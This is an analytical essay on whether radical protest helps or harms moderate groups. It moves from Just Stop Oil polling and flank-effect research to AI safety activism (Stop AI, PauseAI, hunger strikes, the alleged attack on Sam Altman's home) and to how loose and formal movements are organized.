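Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, blockaded the M25 from November 7 to 11, 2022. In *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, Ozden and Ostarek (2023) examined whether the blockade would change opinions of Friends of the Earth, a large and moderate environmental group. They used the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on the Friday before the blockade, and surveyed the same people again from the Monday after it. About 81% of them (1,415) answered the second survey.

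*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more. Social Change Lab, whose researchers worked on the study, said in the Big Issue that people exposed to the protests were also more likely to volunteer, donate or write to their MP.

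This study has strengths that the experiments lack. The protest and both organizations were real, and people had days rather than minutes to form an opinion. Simpson and colleagues had thought a longer gap might favour tarnishing, but the moderates still gained.

The study has no comparison group, however, because everyone in the sample lived through the same two weeks. A United Nations climate summit was also under way in Egypt. The summit could have led people to follow climate news, and so to hear more about Just Stop Oil and warm to Friends of the Earth, even if hearing about Just Stop Oil didn't change their view of Friends of the Earth. The effect also seems to be slight. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, write that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very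 small extent".

Berglund and colleagues also found that British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth from 2022 to 2025. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion, which had by then moved away from disruption, held a march in London at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month. Radicals can therefore take attention away from moderates as well as bring it to them.

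Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of its main demand. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it was asking for. But coverage of licensing tended to rise and fall with coverage of the group, which suggests that the protests helped put the issue on the agenda. This pattern did not hold when coverage of the group was at its highest, because reporters were writing about the protesters themselves.

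### Violence and moral lines

In a 2025 systematic review, Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals usually change how people see moderates, for better or worse. Many of the studies they reviewed found a benefit, but harm seemed more likely when the radicals used violence. According to the summary in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, moderates can benefit even if people dislike the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and feel that the radicals have not crossed a moral line.

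The experiments don't fit this well, because moderates gained support even when radicals threw stones or injured a guard. One reason may be that the injury was only a detail in a made-up article. News coverage of a real injury may last for weeks and tell readers about the guard and the guard's family.

The moral line may also vary between countries. Hendrik Meyer, a media researcher at Hamburg, thinks road blockades by the German group Last Generation probably did more harm than good. He suggests blocking cars in Germany may offend people much as violence does elsewhere. If so, a tactic that helped Friends of the Earth in Britain could hurt a similar group in Germany.

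### Whether people can tell the groups apart

The experiments made it easy for participants to tell moderates from radicals. Participants read a description of each group under its own name and, in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, answered comprehension questions. Those who read the article about fracking also read that the movement had split over tactics. People who glance at a headline about climate protesters get much less help telling the groups apart.

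Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 70% of people can tell the groups apart and warm to the moderates by 3 points on a 100-point scale. The other 30% lump the groups together and cool towards the moderates by 10 points. The average change is:

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 − 3.0 = −0.9

The moderates lose support overall, even though most people now like them better. If 90% of people can tell the groups apart, the result is a gain:

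0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.7 − 1.0 = +1.7

With these reactions, the moderates break even when about 77% of people tell the moderates from the radicals. If the radicals did something so shocking that the rest cooled toward the moderates by 20 points instead of 10, the break-even point would rise to about 87%.

Nobody has measured these shares for a real movement. But nearly everyone in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues probably knew which group was which, so the 4-point gain in their climate experiment may be close to the most that moderates can get. Moderates can try to raise the share by publicly condemning the radicals, which Simpson and colleagues expect would strengthen the benefit. Opponents can try to lower it, as when Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

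Journalists also influence how well people can tell groups apart. Meyer and his colleagues found that German media usually reported on Fridays for Future, which organizes school strikes, in connection with its demands, but mostly presented Last Generation as extremist or criminal. Right-wing populist outlets tended to treat both groups as criminals. Their readers would have more trouble seeing Fridays for Future as the reasonable alternative to Last Generation.

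### Opinion, votes and victories

Researchers also disagree because they measure different things. *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a review by Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues, found that peaceful, lawful protest works best for getting sympathizers to join in. More disruptive protest, including with a violent flank, seems better at getting people who resist a cause to accept policy change. One of the studies behind this view found that conservatives were more likely to support the main policy goals of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests if both peaceful and violent protests had occurred nearby.

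People might concede to protesters to end the disruption, without liking them any better. A survey that asks people whether they would join a protest cannot measure this.

Radical action can also drive voters away from parties sympathetic to the cause. Dasch and colleagues cite the political scientist Omar Wasow's finding that violent protests moved public discussion from civil rights towards social control and led more white Americans to vote Republican. They also cite a study in which a Green party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. By contrast, Grist reports that Germany's Greens did better in areas that had seen climate protests. These findings all come from real elections, but protesters choose where to protest, and those places may already differ from the rest of the country.

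Radicals can also change the terms of a debate. In 2019 Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman published a study of Bill McKibben, an American writer who campaigned for universities and other investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. According to Dasch and colleagues, they found that he had a positive influence on how the media framed the climate debate. His campaign was radical mainly in its demands, so radical demands may affect public debate even if, as Simpson and colleagues found, they do little to increase support for a particular moderate group.

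Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns, some of which had armed groups fighting for the same goal at the same time. Dasch and colleagues report that the armed groups had no significant effect on the outcome, though the same paper gives some reason to think that they can reduce public support for moderates. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, found that radical flanks helped campaigns progress, but a campaign can win concessions along the way and still fail. The campaigns in these studies were trying to overthrow governments or end occupations, so the results may not apply to a group that wants a regulator to inspect companies.

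### From public support to policy

Simpson and colleagues did not check whether people who said they were willing to help the moderates would have done so. For the moderates' gain in support to affect a law, some of these people would have to act, legislators would have to notice, and at least one legislator would have to do something different as a result.

The experiments also leave out bargaining, because the participants had nothing to concede. Haines and the researchers who compare whole campaigns study cases where bargaining took place, but they cannot separate its effects from those of everything else. This gap is serious because bargaining is the mechanism that leads most directly to a law.

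Reviews of the wider research have similar limits. *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review of 50 studies by Laura Thomas-Walters and her colleagues, found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage in favour of climate action, depending on the context and the tactics. It found only moderate evidence that activism gets policymakers to talk more about the climate, which is influence on the agenda and still several steps short of a new law.

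Just Stop Oil's effect on policy is hard to trace. In March 2025 the group announced that it would end its disruptive protests, and claimed that it had won its demand for a ban on new licences. Labour, which had promised to end new licences, had come to power the year before. But the Conservative government had earlier used the group as an argument for issuing new licences. In YouGov polls, supporters of a ban outnumbered opponents in May 2023, but opponents were ahead by July, and supporters led again by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's own arguments, especially about Russia and energy security, probably caused the temporary shift. They conclude that it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

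The protests may also have hurt moderates in a way that opinions of Friends of the Earth don't reflect. Politicians cited Just Stop Oil's tactics when they argued for giving the police and courts more power over protests, and the stricter rules also apply to moderates who want to hold a slow march through a city. Just Stop Oil was not the only cause, since the public already favoured stricter rules before the group appeared. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of people thought prison was the right punishment for a disruptive but nonviolent protest, such as blocking a road. But when a 2024 survey asked specifically about the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil's activists, a majority approved.

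## What protests, hunger strikes and violence did to the AI safety movement

Few people have broken the law to protest against AI, and those who have mostly blocked office doors. Many more have protested lawfully, by marching or, in a few cases, by going on hunger strike. Violence has been rarer still. One man allegedly threatened to kill OpenAI employees in 2025, and prosecutors accuse another of firebombing the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026. Experiments on other movements suggest that tactics like these damage the people who use them, but the results conflict on how they affect moderates.

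### Stop AI breaks with PauseAI

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, came from PauseAI, which would not let them use civil disobedience (breaking a law openly and without violence). "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Reichstadter had already used civil disobedience in 2022, when he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

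In February 2025, police arrested him and two other Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The case drew more publicity that November, when a member of the protesters' defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. In December Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

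The blockades got Stop AI into the news, but OpenAI kept building its models. The group also kept quarreling with the rest of the safety movement. According to Transformer, it criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wants to stop the race to AGI, and one of its most prominent supporters was Emile Torres, a well-known critic of effective altruism. This hostility may have protected the moderates a little, because it is hard to portray an organization as the respectable face of a group that insults it. But PauseAI had once organized a protest with the man Stop AI later accused of threatening AI companies. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI.

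### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on September 1, 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were on hunger strike over AI that month, including those outside Google DeepMind in London. The London protest ended first. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, according to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026).

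A hunger strike can pressure a company if its managers expect the public to blame them for what happens to the striker. That requires a large audience that sympathizes with the striker and knows what he wants. The strikers got press coverage, but neither company agreed to stop developing advanced AI.

The strikes may have mattered more for what the strikers did next. Michaël Trazzi, who had fasted outside DeepMind, later organized Stop the AI Race, a march in March 2026 from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism reports that he called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history up to then. Reichstadter and members of Stop AI also marched. A hunger strike can give a little-known activist a following, though Trazzi might have organized the march even if he had not fasted.

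### The lockdown at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. In a statement that day, Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

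Other activists quickly distanced themselves. Torres condemned Kirchner's alleged actions, and PauseAI US restated its commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and it now has five co-leaders.

Stop AI's members had accepted lawbreaking but not violence, and they apparently kept to that distinction even when it meant reporting one of their own founders. This counts against the idea that people who block doors will also tolerate violence. But the group's public commitment to nonviolence did not stop that founder from allegedly abandoning it. Reporters were still bringing up the lockdown the next spring, when someone attacked Altman's home, although nobody had shown any connection between the two men.

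### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who, according to court filings, feared that AI would cause human extinction.

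*Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that California prosecutors charged the suspect with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively, and the US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

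Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis, and the judge ordered an evaluation. In June, police were investigating whether anyone had helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). By July 8, his lawyer was saying that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it for the moment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. No court had yet decided whether he was guilty or why he had acted.

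His known link to PauseAI was slight. He had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. PauseAI said that he had never had a role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Elmore added that the server was open to the public and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organize.

Stop AI had an even looser link to Moreno-Gama, which it took a few days to find. On the day of the attack, the group said that to the best of its knowledge, nobody who had ever been associated with it was involved (Common Dreams, 2026). Four days later, it said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum some months before and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped taking part. Both statements can be honest, since joining a forum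 hardly makes someone an associate. But a group that denies any connection and then has to describe one may seem to be hiding something. It would do better to say at first only that it is checking its records.

Both groups condemned the attack. So did the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate over AI. Altman called for calmer rhetoric but also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

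The attack came as Elmore, of PauseAI US, was on her way to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill and meet members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking her about the firebombing. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" and was having to switch back and forth between the two subjects. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, said its members were also anxious about being associated with the attack.

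### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

Some supporters of the industry blamed people who warn about AI. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser and technology investor, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* quotes him and reports that San Francisco's district attorney pleaded for less incendiary language.

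Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, made the argument more carefully. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but said that constant talk of imminent extinction can lead young, anxious people looking for a purpose to conclude that they must do something extreme, even if nobody tells them to.

One reply was that the industry gives the same warnings. AI executives have often said that their technology could cause a disaster, and Altman backed the 2023 statement on AI risk. These statements make it awkward for the industry to blame only its critics, but they don't show that the warnings are harmless, since both Altman and PauseAI could frighten the same person.

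A better reply separates the effect of a warning from its truth. Suppose a health agency reports that a laboratory is handling a dangerous virus carelessly, and a frightened man attacks one of the scientists. The agency should think about how it words its next report, but it still shouldn't keep quiet about the virus. Krishnan's charge is therefore much more persuasive to someone who already thinks the danger of extinction is imaginary, because in that person's view the warnings do harm and bring no benefit.

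We also can't tell from a single case how much the warnings contributed. Many people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, he might have fixed on some other fear had he never heard the warnings, or fear of AI might have turned his illness into an attack. People also make threats over AI in disputes that have little to do with extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data center. The councillor found a note opposing data centers, though the police had not named a suspect or a motive. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers.

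Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want to regulate AI with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups and argued that ignoring their concerns could make some people more extreme. Sizemore similarly said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but neither offered evidence that such organizing prevents violence over AI. Moreno-Gama had found two protest groups online, and if the charges against him are true, they did not keep him from violence.

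Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a position between the two. He did not think the safety community was to blame, but he said that people can think arguments about such high stakes justify extreme action when they don't, so the work of preventing radicalization has to be continuous. Banning violent talk is only a small part of that work. Stop AI's rule kept such talk off its forum, but after Moreno-Gama stopped posting, nobody there could tell how he was doing. A group could also train moderators to recognize someone in distress and know whom to call.

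### Protests at Anthropic in late 2026

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. That month it had also disclosed that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research set by its own safety policy. The disclosure drew attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems with less and less human help.

More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its IPO. They included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from the company in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who had founded his own campaign group, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Another participant, Raemon (2026), explained his reasons beforehand in the LessWrong post *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*. He wanted the government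 to ban recursive self-improvement or the companies to give it up voluntarily. He thought Anthropic was overconfident about managing it and was lobbying for rules far too weak to make the world safe.

These people had moved towards the outside game without breaking the law, but a few others did break it. By mid-afternoon, when most of the crowd had gone home, police had arrested at least four people for blocking the building's front doors. One was Reichstadter, whom a photo caption in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) correctly calls a co-founder of Stop AI, although the group says it removed him the year before.

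KQED and Pho's outlet, Mission Local, both put the arrests in their headlines. At most a few percent of the protesters had blocked the doors, but someone who read only the headlines would have learned more about these few than about the demand for a ban. Still, some editors may have run the story because of the arrests.

Protesters also blocked the doors of the Nasdaq building in New York that day, and police made at least four arrests. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a different coalition, which objected to the risk to workers' pensions and to the military's use of Anthropic's models. KQED's summary nevertheless describes "anti-AI protests" in both cities "over AI risk". Safety groups can therefore get a reputation from the actions of people who belong to other organizations and have a different main concern.

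A few days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He posted daily updates from November 23. A second person joined him the next day, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him at a table set with empty plates. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He also wanted it to add a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" to all its products.

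These demands went far beyond what the company was likely to accept, but he did not insist on all of them. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would stop if any one of them was met. They included finding a better use for his time and his health declining past limits he had set. These terms made the strike safer for him but reduced the pressure on Anthropic, which could expect him to stop without a concession. He relied on embarrassment instead, saying that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad press for the company (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). He planned to protest at OpenAI next.

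Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. On December 2, the tenth day of the strike, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Many of them would answer that urgency doesn't justify a tactic unless it works.

### Looking for a flank effect

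None of the reports on these events includes a poll on attitudes toward a moderate safety group before and after. The Inquirer mentions polls in which most Americans were pessimistic about AI's future impact, mainly because of concerns about work and human relationships. Stanford University's annual AI Index found growing nervousness about the technology, but it was published three days after the firebombing, so most of its data will be older. Neither source can show a flank effect, because people can become more worried about AI while trusting those who warn about it less.

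Donation figures are missing too. The clearest jump in membership was at PauseAI UK after Coxon's resignation in September. He gave up a job at the company he was criticizing, and he broke no law and harmed nobody. Alarming news about AI that month may explain part of the rise, but no comparable rise is on record after any of the blockades, hunger strikes or attacks.

Lawful protest evidently continued in London and San Francisco after the firebombing. PauseAI's London crowds apparently grew from about 300 in February 2026, before the attack, to about 1,000 in November. In San Francisco, more than 100 people attended the lawful rally in November, seven months after the attack. But the crowds might have been larger without the attack, and the organizers and occasions were different.

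Blockades have hardly grown. Police arrested three people at OpenAI in February 2025 and about four at Anthropic in November 2026, so the earlier blockade does not appear to have led many more people to take part in one.

Lawmakers' reactions would be especially useful evidence, but Goldman does not report how Elmore's meetings with members of Congress in Washington went. Cancellations after the attack would have been direct evidence of harm to a moderate group, though Elmore might have benefited if members had asked her to explain how PauseAI differed from the suspect. The critics Goldman and the Inquirer quote are an adviser, a prosecutor and a researcher, not lawmakers.

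Press coverage offers the best direct evidence, and it is mixed. Goldman introduces PauseAI and Stop AI together as "anti-AI groups facing questions", the kind of association Leicht feared. But Goldman also explains that the groups split over breaking the law, and quotes Elmore at length on democratic methods. Readers who finished the article would be better able to tell the groups apart. The "anti-AI" label was also in use before the attack. In November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained that Transformer's guide called them anti-AI, and Transformer updated the guide to clarify that not all the groups oppose all AI.

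The coverage also shows that a group can be moderate in one comparison and radical in another. PauseAI is more moderate than Stop AI but less moderate than the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. After the firebombing, PauseAI had to explain 34 messages by someone it barely knew, while the Associated Press quoted the Future of Life Institute only as one of the groups that condemned the violence. Goldman mentioned that the institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, but as background and not as an accusation. PauseAI may have absorbed most of the suspicion, with little of it reaching the institute, but nobody has measured this.

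Disruption could change policy if protesters agreed to stop in return for concessions, but there is no sign of such bargaining. Four people blocking a doorway cause little trouble once the police have removed them. A lone attacker may do much more harm, but neither PauseAI nor anyone else could promise that he would stop, so a concession to PauseAI would not have made Altman safer.

### How to measure the effect

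A useful study would have to start before the next confrontation. Organizers announce most lawful protests in advance, as they did for the one on November 19, so researchers could survey people the week before and the week after. They can't time surveys this way for violence, so they would need a standing panel of people who answer the same questions every month.

The questions should name particular groups. Participants would rate the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI, Stop AI and an unrelated technology charity, and say whether they support specific policies, such as mandatory testing or a pause. They would also say which groups they think work together, to show how many people can tell the groups apart.

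The unrelated charity helps to separate the effect of a protest from other changes in opinion. Suppose support for the Center for AI Safety rises from 40 to 43 points out of 100 after a blockade, while support for the charity rises from 50 to 52. The estimated effect is:

(43 − 40) − (52 − 50) = 3 − 2 = +1 point

This assumes that support for both would have changed by the same amount without the blockade. That would be a poor assumption in a month like November 2026, when Anthropic's share sale and its disclosure about AI research were also in the news. Researchers could therefore add an experiment and show a real report about the protest to a random half of a new sample and an unrelated report to the other half. The number of people needed in each half is roughly

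*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is Cohen's *d*. The two numbers in brackets give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an effect of 0.14, the size that Simpson and colleagues found, each half needs about 800 people. For an effect half as large, it needs about 3,200.

Surveys would miss much of what matters to the groups, so the study should also collect records of what people did.

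| Record | What to compare | What would suggest harm to moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and membership | Weekly totals for each group, for at least two months on either side of the event | Fewer new donors or more cancellations, with no similar fall at unrelated charities |
| Turnout | Crowds at lawful protests by the same organizer in the same city | Smaller crowds after the event, when publicity and news about AI were otherwise similar |
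| Lawmakers | Meetings requested, held and cancelled, and public statements about each group | More cancellations, or statements that tie moderates to the radicals |
| Press | How articles describe the moderates and whether they mention their demands | More articles that call moderates extremists, or fewer that explain what they want |

The people who classify the articles should not know the dates, because someone who expects a backlash may find one in any article written after an attack. The groups could begin with their own records. PauseAI, for example, presumably knows how many people joined and left its Discord server in the weeks around April 10, and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

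## Does a name that nobody owns gain influence or lose control?

PauseAI had to answer for the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home because he had joined its open chat server. The same openness brought PauseAI its first volunteers. Scholars of social movements have long disagreed about whether a movement gains or loses more by letting people join and use its name without permission.

### How loose movements grow and where they struggle

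The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine made the classic case for loose organization in their 1970 book *People, Power, Change*. They studied the Pentecostal revival and Black Power and found that both consisted of many small groups, each with its own leader, which split and multiplied but kept in touch through friendships, travelling speakers and shared beliefs. Gerlach and Hine saw advantages in this structure, which looked like disorder to outsiders. Each group recruits from a different circle of people and can learn from the others' failures, and an opponent who gets rid of one leader leaves all the others in place.

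In 2012 the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg described a kind of organizing on social media that they called connective action. People share a slogan loose enough to fit their own lives and add their own stories, and they no longer have to join an organization and learn its doctrine. During Occupy Wall Street, for example, people posted photographs of themselves holding handwritten accounts of their debts and lost jobs under the slogan "We are the 99 percent".

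In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman accepted that ideas can spread without formal organization, but argued that spreading them does not put them into effect if they require "coordinated political power". A woman who reads about feminism can change how she and her husband divide the housework, but changing a law takes a national campaign, which only formal organizations such as the National Organization for Women could run. Members of informal groups could join these campaigns but had no say in choosing them.

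The essay itself spread without anyone in charge. In a note quoted in Duke University's library catalogue, Freeman says people all over the world reprinted, cut and translated it, usually without her permission or knowledge. Cathy Levine's *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) criticised the essay and defended small leaderless groups. Her defence works best for a movement that mainly wants to change how its own members live. It helps much less with AI, because changing how members live does not stop a company from training a model.

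The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the organizers of the 1963 March on Washington learned to make decisions together during the months they spent arranging buses and loudspeakers. Protesters who gather a similar crowd in days through social media have had no such practice. During the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, the Turkish government offered talks, but the protesters had no accepted way to choose negotiators or respond. Such movements often enter what Tufekci calls a "tactical freeze", in which they keep repeating the tactic that first brought them together because nobody has the authority to change it.

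### Three names compared

The AI debate includes a label that nobody owns (e/acc), a federation (PauseAI) and a political spending network with donors and managers (Leading the Future).

| Question | e/acc | PauseAI | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the name? | Anyone | Chapters licensed by the international organization, and PauseAI US, a separate legal entity | The network's own committees |
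| Who speaks for it? | Nobody officially, though reporters turn to Guillaume Verdon | The international leaders, national chapters and, in the United States, Holly Elmore | Its managers, though its donors' remarks also make news |
| Who can expel people? | Nobody | The international organization can remove a chapter, but apparently not PauseAI US | Its managers can dismiss staff |
| Who can strike a deal? | Nobody | Each organization, for itself only | Its managers can choose whom to support, but may not coordinate with candidates |

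The e/acc label survived Forbes's unmasking of Verdon, as Gerlach and Hine would expect. It also survives disagreements easily, because people who dislike the founders' direction can invent a variant such as d/acc. But a senator would gain little by offering to override state AI laws if accelerationists accepted mandatory testing, because even if Verdon agreed, thousands of people using the same label could denounce the deal.

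Leading the Future can make decisions and pay for them, but its critics know whom to put pressure on, as Greg Brockman's withdrawn donation showed. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that another major donor, Ron Conway, regretted giving, and that the network received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. They write for Transformer, whose funders favour AI safety, but the donation figure comes from the network's own federal filing. Nobody could put this kind of pressure on e/acc, because it has no budget for a donor to cut off.

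The network was founded to discourage AI regulation, and having managers did not keep it to that purpose either. It spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who wanted more regulation and co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its managers may have had good electoral reasons for supporting him.

### PauseAI's federation and its money

PauseAI used to run much as Freeman described. About twenty people shaped its direction, different ones came to each meeting, and many decisions were made on a sprawling Discord server. After the leadership changed in December 2025, a small paid team took over and began recording decisions in a database, under the rule that anything not written down does not exist. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Da Rui and Fournes compare the new federation to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can act without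 waiting for the brain. The federation has more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people apply to volunteer each month.

Written rules address part of Freeman's complaint, because newcomers can learn how the organization makes decisions. But she also wanted people in authority to answer to those who had chosen them. PauseAI's executives report to a board, while senior volunteers and chapter leaders give advice through a council. Members who dislike a decision can complain or leave, but they have no obvious way to overturn it.

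PauseAI's formal structure makes it easier for the group to change course. It removed "temporary" from its call for a pause because some people thought the word implied that researchers would soon solve the safety problem. More than 700 people had already signed, so the group offered to remove the name of anyone who objected. The change was small and made the demand stricter. Persuading supporters to accept a weaker demand in exchange for a law would be harder.

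In June 2026, da Rui and Fournes expected the central organization to run out of money in October. They estimated that $300,000 a year would keep the executive team working and pay for two conferences. About $1 million would also cover a policy director, new regional organizers and more help for chapters, and $3.5 million would add paid campaigns. Fournes later wrote that a large donation should fund the organization for two more months, and that if the money did run out, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers.

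Some chapters would cope better than others. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year and had funding from the international organization only until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. But it was still active that autumn, and Mills reports a PauseAI rally on November 21. That fits Gerlach and Hine's view that local groups can outlast trouble at the centre, though the chapter may have found another donor.

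Its growth that September also resembles the sudden crowds Tufekci studied. Tens of thousands of people signed up, far more than an organization used to 200 volunteer applications a month could train. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that groups that have long gone without money can become too cautious to act when an opportunity comes. Gates founded a grassroots group and is sympathetic to the cause, but the warning suggests popular support may not help much if nobody has paid for organizers beforehand.

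### Two organizations with one name

PauseAI and PauseAI US had encouraged people to see them as parts of one movement. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore called PauseAI "the overarching name of the movement" and described her organization as its official but legally separate American branch. The international group's website listed her among the leaders of what it called its national chapters. The two groups also shared a funder, the Future of Life Institute, whose *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to Elmore's group. That was more than a third of what the international organization had spent in about three years.

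Around September 2026, PauseAI sent its supporters an email disowning the American group's leaders. In the email, quoted in a LessWrong discussion called *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore had publicly condemned people who worked for AI companies or defended them, and had called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI developers. She argued that the situation was an emergency, that polite criticism was too easy to ignore, and that confrontation brought in donations and recruits.

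Many commenters thought PauseAI had gone too far in treating criticism of someone's character as close to violence. Some also defended the trials, because they saw a court as an alternative to violence. But others said the shared name had misled them. One had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of the American group's actions. Another had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed the whole organization approved of Elmore's approach. These are the reactions of a few people on one forum, but its readers follow AI safety closely, and some of them still had not known that the groups were separate.

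The shared name is a problem for anyone who hopes that Elmore will help more moderate groups. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its impact comes from making more moderate measures possible. The host of Doom Debates, a show about AI risk, similarly said in the discussion that when Elmore goes further than others, it becomes easier for him to speak bluntly. She may well have that effect on him. But an outsider who thinks there is only one PauseAI cannot see the international organization as the reasonable alternative to PauseAI US, so if that person dislikes what Elmore says, it hurts both groups.

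The split may also have reduced PauseAI's influence over Elmore. Freeman noticed that the women's movement's "stars" stopped feeling responsible to it once other members had attacked them. Elmore still runs an organization with PauseAI in its name, in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. Her group trains supporters to lobby and arranges meetings with congressional offices, as it did at the Washington conference described in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. If a member of Congress asked what PauseAI would accept, she could answer for PauseAI US, but the international organization could contradict her.

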